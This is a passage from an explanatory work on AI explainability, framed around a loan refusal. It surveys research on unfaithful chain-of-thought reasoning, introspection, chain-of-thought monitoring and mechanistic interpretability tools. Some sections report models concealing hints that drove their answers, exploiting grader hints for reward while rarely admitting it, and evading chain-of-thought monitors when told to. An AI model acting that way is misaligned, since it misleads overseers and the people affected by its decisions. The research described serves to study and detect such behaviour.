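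In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can help to produce the answer, much as working on paper helps with long division. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers. But the text records only a fraction of the computation, because each pass through the network's layers produces only one token. The network could arrive at "refuse" while processing the postcode and then write several sensible steps about debt that lead to that answer.

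Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented chains of thought as a way to interpret a model.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. They asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

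The researchers then traced the computation inside the network and found two parallel paths and no carrying. One path handled rough sizes, so a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gave a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but learned to add by whatever method gave the right answer. Training did little to make its explanations match its method. The explanation is therefore plausible but not faithful, even though the answer is correct and the method it describes would have worked.

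Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only part of the computation, so they cannot rule out a carrying step that they missed. But other models don't seem to add the way schools teach either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by something like turning a clock hand.

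Reasoning written before the answer can be just as misleading. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer as 4. The model can't easily compute such a cosine. Its written steps gave the cosine as 0.8 and the final answer as 4, but the trace showed that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, the written steps looked just as ordinary, and the trace matched them.

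### Planting a hint

Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, so most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or an answer attributed to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

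Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion and code that appeared to reveal the grader's answer. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit the hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

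Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model acting as judge, classified the chain of thought as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second procedure, which searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave a figure of 82.6%. The table shows five of the 12 models, with separate keyword counts for the reasoning and the final answer.

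| Model | Hint acknowledged, single judge | Hint acknowledged, keywords and panel | Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

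The last column matters most to the applicant, because a lender would probably send her only the final answer, not the reasoning. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. The keyword count can't establish that, since a final answer may leave out the hint merely because the answer is short. Either way, someone who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's answer never learns about the hint.

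The choice of judge also greatly affects the results. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the single judge found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while the keyword procedure found one in 97.3%. Much of that gap probably comes from chains of thought that mention the professor without making clear that the professor's view determined the answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is also nearly twice the 39% Chen and colleagues reported, although Young's hints were more explicit.

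In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test on 30 models and also failed to reproduce the DeepSeek figures. R1 looked far more faithful than in the original paper when a recent Claude model was the judge, but the result came close to the published one when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, an older model. The percentages in these studies therefore depend on both the model tested and the judge, and it makes little sense to quote any of them as the rate at which language models accurately report their reasoning.

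Redwood also found that all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some models might have reached the correct answer without the hint on a second try, but the gap was still 19 points after Redwood removed the questions where that had happened. An automated research system did much of the work, and the researcher who ran it was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. When a hint is correct, a model can write a sound argument for the same answer without mentioning the hint. Similarly, if the applicant's postcode tips the decision but her debts would also justify it, the written reasoning may well mention only the debts.

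Zaman (2025) argues in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make chains of thought look worse than they are. When models were allowed to write more, a larger share mentioned the hint, up to 90% in some settings. A hint can also change the written steps without being mentioned in them, and those steps can then change the answer. The chain of thought then helps produce the answer, even though it leaves out where the steps came from. This is a fair point about what the test measures, but someone who wants to know whether a forbidden consideration affected her case needs the information that was left out.

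Models also give unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving the same yes-or-no answer to ordinary benchmark questions that logically require opposite answers, and arguing differently for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, though not entirely so. Researchers are now trying to train models to be more faithful, but each method targets one measure of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the gains may not carry over to other measures.

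### Can a model report its own internal state?

The design of a transformer does not prevent a language model from having access to its own computation, although the addition case might suggest that it has none. *Latent Introspection* (2026) points out that a transformer stores results from earlier tokens and can use them when it processes later ones. Some trace of how the model reached 95 may therefore still be available when the user asks about it.

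*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study, sets out four criteria for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that changing the state changes the report. The state must affect the report through the network's internal processing, because otherwise a model could infer its state by reading its own earlier output, as any onlooker could. Finally, the network must represent the state in some way before the model puts it into words.

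To test this, researchers find the feature for a concept, such as a particular word, and add it to the network's activations while the model processes unrelated text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) told the model that a "thought" would be injected on half the trials and asked on each trial whether it detected one. The other half were controls, used to identify a model that always answers yes. The visible text doesn't change, so a model that names the right concept can't have read it there.

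Anthropic concluded that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but noted that their self-reports are often inaccurate. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested, generally did best, although the trend across models was complicated. In September 2026 *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* came to a similar view, finding signs that networks process information about an internal state, and regulate whether to report it, before they generate an answer. These claims describe how information moves through a network and leave open whether the model experiences anything.

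Detecting one injected concept is much simpler than explaining a refusal, which depends on many features acting together. The researchers know the right answer in these experiments because they injected the concept themselves. With a real decision, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so checking the model's report would mean examining the network anyway.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

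Some researchers think these results matter less than they seem to, at least for people who monitor AI systems. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought is a tool that a model has to use when a task is too hard to do without it. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, noted that the Anthropic hints it replicated were trivial to understand. A model doesn't need to write anything down to follow "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", so it is unsurprising that its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint.

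METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Any model that then solved the problem must have used the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues too hard to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate detector, which was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that didn't.

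These numbers are impressive, but METR was lenient about what counted as faithful. A chain of thought passed if it showed every major step, even if it gave a false source for them. In one of METR's examples, the model attributes a calculation to a dream and still passes, because a monitor could see the calculation. That standard may be good enough for catching sabotage, but a lender's explanation to a rejected applicant would be inadequate if it gave a false source for the decision. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

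*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested the argument on 11 models from six families. Simple hints gave away the answer, while complex ones had to be worked out, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4", with A as 0, B as 1 and so on. (X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.) With simple hints, the rate at which models chose the hinted answer without saying why was 3 to 38 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than the rate at which they chose it with no hint. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points higher.

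This supports METR, with two qualifications. Models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them, which would not be evidence about their openness. Which tasks are too hard to do without a chain of thought also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed one to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Encouragingly, models usually wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

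A loan decision based on income, debt and postcode is an easy task by this standard. A capable model could make it without writing out its reasoning, so the argument for monitoring written reasoning to catch difficult, dangerous behaviour gives the applicant very little assurance about how the decision was made.

The range of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning also appears to be growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve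 significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra also uses a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes a token. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident the design had not caused the decline. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

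## How does mechanistic interpretability trace a decision?

A chain of thought leaves out most of what a network computes, so researchers have to study the activations to find the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this work as a cycle. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the network's behaviour. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the proposal and try again. Anthropic has documented one version of this cycle in detail. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that added 36 and 59.

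### Why single units are hard to read

Tracing a decision through a network's units, usually called neurons, is difficult because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition. A network seems to represent far more concepts than it has units, which it can do by giving each concept a direction (a particular mixture of units) instead of its own unit.

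A layer with only two units can represent three concepts, for example, that a text mentions Texas, that it rhymes, and that it is in French. It can represent them as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each concept needed its own unit, the layer could represent only two of them.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

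Unit 1 changes for all three features, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Each feature can still be read by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in its row and adding the results. A French text that doesn't rhyme or mention Texas produces the activations (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for French is 1, and the other two readings are −0.5. If the network sets negative readings to zero, only the French reading is left.

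Superposition fails when too many features are active at once. A rhyming French text produces (−1, 0), which gives the right two features at half strength. A rhyming French text about Texas produces (0, 0), the same as a text with none of the three features. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so few features are usually active at the same time. Real layers also have thousands of units, which leaves room for an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to one another. Their readings therefore interfere much less than in this example.

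### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

In the example the three directions are known. In a real network nobody knows them, or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of candidate directions from a large sample of the first network's activations. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

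Here x is the list of activations at one point in the original network. The encoder W_enc has a row for each candidate feature, which it uses to compute that feature's reading, as in the example. The b terms are fixed offsets, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero. The result, f, lists how active each feature is. The decoder W_dec holds each feature's direction and adds up the directions of the active features to produce x̂, an attempted reconstruction of x. For the French text, f would be (0, 0, 1) and x̂ would be (−0.5, −0.87).

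Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction, but it isn't enough on its own, because a dictionary with more features than x has entries can rebuild x in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The sum penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from a few features. An analyst chooses λ, and a higher value gives a shorter, more readable list of features but a less accurate reconstruction. Training could also shrink the sum without using fewer features, by making every f tiny and every direction in the decoder very long, so designers usually fix the length of the directions.

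The features that training produces are unlabeled directions, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters. Their survey also lists known defects, such as features that never activate and dictionaries that differ between training runs. These defects matter a good deal in judging how far to trust the results.

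### Standing in for the computation

An autoencoder shows what a network represents at one point, but not how the network computed it. A transformer computes its representations using attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each token. MLP layers do this with units like the one that multiplied the loan applicant's income by 4.

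Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that autoencoder features are hard to trace through an MLP layer. Each feature is typically a mixture of a great many units, and each unit switches on at its own point, so the circuit becomes too large to follow. They instead explored transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas autoencoders rebuild their own input. A transcoder has more units than the original layer but uses only a few at a time, so people can trace a computation through its features instead of the original units.

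Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP layer from there on:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The activations entering layer ℓ are x^ℓ, the features read there are a^ℓ, and the predicted output of that MLP layer is ŷ^ℓ. This prediction adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones. JumpReLU keeps a feature at zero until its reading passes a threshold. As with the autoencoder, training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The penalty on each feature levels off as the feature gets stronger, so the total depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million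 features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Letting a feature write to many layers makes the results much shorter. When researchers gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. That is easier to read, but the original model may have passed the signal from layer to layer. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* shows that this kind of error can happen, using a toy model whose workings were known. There, a cross-layer transcoder rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of single steps.

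Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP layer. Small errors compound from layer to layer, so the replacement model often produces a different next token from the original. For a given prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which adds back the error at each layer and copies the original's attention patterns. These corrections force its output to match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

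### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the possible output tokens. An arrow from a node s to a later node t has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the arrow would be 1.2. If the only other arrows into that feature were 0.9 and −0.3, its input would be 1.8, and it would become active if that passed its threshold. (These numbers are invented.) The arrows into a feature always add up to its input, because the researchers have frozen everything else in the model that would make the arithmetic non-linear.

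Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. For example, the researchers asked a model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly wrote "DAG". The graph contained clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost nothing from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mostly affected where the model attended, which the method can't explain. Tracing also stops at error nodes, because they have no incoming arrows.

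A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes those with little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove nine nodes in ten while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features instead of errors. For one acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

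The researchers then group related nodes by hand, because no automatic method proved good enough. For example, three features on the word "Digital" responded to different spellings and contexts, but the researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. The published diagrams therefore depend partly on human judgment about which differences to ignore.

### Testing the graph on the original model

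A graph describes the replacement model, so any claim about the original model needs a separate test. That test must do more than find a feature in the original. Researchers have long trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect information in a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Sawant and Krejčí note that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. An intervention can test whether it does.

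Researchers use three main interventions. Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. If v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations, one way to remove the feature is to replace h with h − (h·v)v. Steering pushes the activations along a direction by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets how hard to push. Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on a different input. The effect of a patch is

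$$E=M\bigl(x;\ a\leftarrow a(x')\bigr)-M(x)$$

M measures the output, for instance the model's score for one word minus its score for another. M(x) is its value on the original input x, and the other term is its value when the model reruns on x with the activation a taken from its run on x′. Dividing E by M(x′) − M(x) gives the share of the difference between the two inputs' outputs that the patch reproduces. A share of 0 means the patch didn't change M, and a share of 1 means it changed M as much as replacing the whole input would. Shares for different components don't have to add up to 1, because several components may perform the same function.

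The addition example shows how such a test can support an explanation without confirming every detail. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 36 + 59 with 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would if the model had added 9 to itself. This fits the explanation that the model computes last digits on a separate path. But suppressing the features for the 9 of 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact digits.

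Some tests are also easier to pass than they look. When testing cross-layer features, the researchers hold the model's activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed to match.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the output would be the same either way.

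The researchers computed the attribution graph, labelled its features from examples of text that activated them, and sorted them into groups. One path ran from "Dallas" to a group of Texas features and then to features that promote the word "Austin". Another ran from "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals, and then to "Austin". The labels are approximate. For example, one of the Texas features responds to text about the state's law and government, but only its connection to Texas is relevant here. The graph also contained a feature that makes the model less likely to output "Austin" just when it is about to. The researchers often find such features in late layers and suspect that these features regulate confidence, but aren't sure.

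After settling on the groups, the researchers tested them in the original model by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal value. This changes the activations more than removing the group would.

| Group suppressed | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" features weakened; "say a capital" features largely unaffected | Capitals of other states |
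| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" features weakened; Texas features largely unaffected | — |
| Say a capital | — | Words that aren't capitals |

(A dash marks an effect not described here.) These results fit two partly separate paths, one that selects the state and one that leads the model to name a capital.

For the most persuasive test, the researchers traced a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in their place. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not produce the capital of California, so some later part of the network must take a state as its input and find the capital. When the researchers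 substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to inject the features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less naturally.

The swap doesn't show that the model uses only this route. The graph also has direct positive arrows from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the shortcut exists alongside the two-step path. The model therefore both reasoned and remembered, and Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

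### What a trace of the loan decision would look for

Suppose the lender's model is a language model that reads the applicant's form and covering letter and outputs "approve" or "refuse". A researcher would compute the graph for "refuse" and look for intermediate steps between the form and that word. One group of features might respond to heavy debt, and another, activated by the postcode, might respond to districts where many people default. The graph might also contain a direct arrow from the postcode to "refuse", like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

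M is the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "refuse". On the applicant's form M is −0.8, so the model refuses her. In a second run, with the postcode across the river, M is +0.6. Anyone who can run the model could find this difference of 1.4 without looking inside it, and the difference shows that the postcode mattered. The researcher would then patch only the "high-default district" features from the second run into the first. If M rose to +0.3, the patch would account for 1.1 of the 1.4, or 79%, and the model would approve her. That would mean most of the postcode's influence runs through those features.

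A model could use a postcode to estimate default rates, the cost of housing, or the applicant's ethnicity, and changing the postcode on the form alters all of these estimates at once. Patching them separately could show an auditor which one the decision depended on. But the auditor would still be relying on somebody's label for each group of features, and if the model had mixed ethnicity and default rates into a single feature, the patch could not separate their effects.

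Much of the decision would also lie outside the graph. Attention connects the figure £12,000 with the word "debt" beside it, but the graph would take that connection as given, without explaining it. No trace of the model could show that she had already paid off part of the £12,000, or why a manager chose a particular cut-off.

### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They relied on their own judgement of what was satisfying because they had no external standard for when an explanation was finished. When they looked for evidence that the model plans its rhymes in advance, they found features for the planned word in about half the poems. They can't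 tell whether the dictionary lacked the features in the other poems or the model hadn't planned.

A more objective measure is how often the full replacement model, before anyone adds the errors back, predicts the same next token as the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, and their largest transcoder matched the original on 50% of prompts. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivially easy ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku fitted less closely, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model. In the local replacement model, the effects of an intervention also diverged further from those in the original as they passed through more layers, which is one reason to be careful about long chains of arrows.

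None of these rates applies directly to the loan example, because an application with a covering letter is far longer than a sentence about Dallas, and graphs grow quickly with the length of the text. If the success rate for loans were about a quarter, three in four applicants who asked for a trace would not get a satisfactory one.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia hosts their work. Goodfire published its own account in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs and lets users set features to any value. An outsider can therefore trace a model if its weights are public and somebody has trained transcoders for it, but a lender's private system is unlikely to meet these conditions.

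### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a way to read intermediate steps without first training a dictionary of millions of features. Researchers can use it to find activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either now or later.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, the equivalent of a gradient when there are many outputs. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and token t would alter the final layer's activations at that token and every later token t′. They average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

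$$J_{\ell}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}h_{\ell})\bigr)$$

W_U is the table the model uses to convert its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1. The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list of words. An older technique, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the middle layers. It works reasonably well near the end of the network but gives poor results earlier, where the activations are in a different format. J_ℓ corrects for that difference. Averaging also separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular sentence.

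For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swap the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changes from 8 to 6. This repeats the Dallas experiment with a simpler tool, which the researchers could use on many more prompts. In 50 two-step factual questions, the expected new answer ranked first after such swaps in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

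The researchers also swapped the directions for the answers, to check whether the "spider" direction contains a bit of "8", in which case swapping the animals could change the answer directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model finds the animal before it finds the number of legs.

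The researchers call the set of activations they can build by combining a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations, yet it has an outsized role in multi-step reasoning. To measure this, they made a separate representation of each intermediate concept and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

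Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers had Claude do several tasks with Spanish passages, each time replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
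| Say whether the passage switches language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" showed up in the lens in all four tasks, but the swap affected only the first two. In another experiment, the lens didn't show information that the model was using. Claude continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer.

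Given both results, the lens might show "postcode" during a refusal that didn't depend on it, or show nothing when the postcode determined the outcome. Routine classification may well be the kind of task that bypasses the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the J-space's most active contents throughout a text reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. If a loan decision works like sentiment classification, the lens could miss most of it.

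The basic lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The word "workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, but Anthropic says its results don't settle whether Claude feels anything. Anthropic has released code for the method, and *J-Space*, a blog post hosted by Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

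### Turning activations into sentences

Single words are a crude way to describe a computation, so some researchers train language models to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training questions have known answers, such as what text surrounds the passage that produced the activations. An investigator can ask a trained oracle about new activations without building a tool for each question. The oracles could also report information that a model had acquired through extra training and that didn't appear in the prompt, even though they weren't trained on activations from such models.

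Natural Language Autoencoders use the same basic plan as a sparse autoencoder, with a sentence in place of the list of features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the design, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert h-R(z)\bigr\rVert^2,\qquad z=V(h)$$

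The model V writes the description z, and the model R rebuilds the activation h from z. Nobody has to supply the right answers, and the reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the description captures.

It doesn't measure whether the words are true. The descriptions make false claims about the text the original model was reading, and more training doesn't make these claims less frequent. R only needs a description that helps it rebuild the activation, and a false sentence that points in roughly the right direction can do that.

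Oracles can also miss what an investigator is looking for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models built for a guessing game, in which each model keeps a secret word. Training an oracle on activations from these models could give it blind spots for particular concepts, even though such training might be expected to make it a better specialist. Those blind spots would be a serious fault in a tool for auditing hidden information.

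These methods bring back a problem from the previous section, because the explanation is again fluent text from a language model. If an oracle reported that a refusal depended on the applicant's postcode, that would be worth investigating, but a researcher would still have to intervene on the activations and see whether the decision changed.

### Training networks that are easier to trace

All of these methods try to interpret a network that ordinary training has made hard to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues instead changed the training, forcing most of the weights to zero so that each unit connects to only a few others. This leaves fewer connections to trace in the network itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once but leaves the original network unchanged.

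Researchers compared sparse and ordinary networks by removing as much of each network as they could while it still performed a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks than in ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead deleted the circuit and kept everything else, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the small circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task.

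*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In an ordinary network, a weight rarely has a meaning of its own because it can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. In sparse networks trained on computer code and simple stories, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights seemed to have their own meaning, far more than in ordinary networks. The zero weights need no explanation, so relatively little of the network is left unexplained.

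These sparse networks keep only some of the language ability of ordinary ones, and nobody has shown that the approach works at the size of a commercial assistant. A lender with a modest task might accept that trade-off, as it might with a points card. For models that already exist, Gao and colleagues propose "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between an ordinary network and a sparse one trained alongside it. Training requires the two to work together even when some layers come from one and some from the other. A researcher could then look for a circuit in the sparse network and use the bridges to test it in the ordinary one.

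## Is mechanistic explanation different in kind?

Interpretability researchers traditionally recognised two kinds of explanation. Some models, like the points card, are readable because of how people built them, and post hoc methods explain the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability is a third kind. The distinction matters because if tracing a circuit is one more post hoc method, it may well share the weaknesses of SHAP and saliency maps, however sophisticated its tools are.

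### An explanation already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a post hoc explanation can be a just-so story, which matches the model's outputs on some inputs without describing how the model produces them. But a network does go through a definite series of steps. They think these steps already amount to an explanation, which they call the ur-explanation, so researchers can extract it instead of making one up.

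This gives them a stricter test. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that

$$s_i\approx x_i\quad\text{for every layer } i$$

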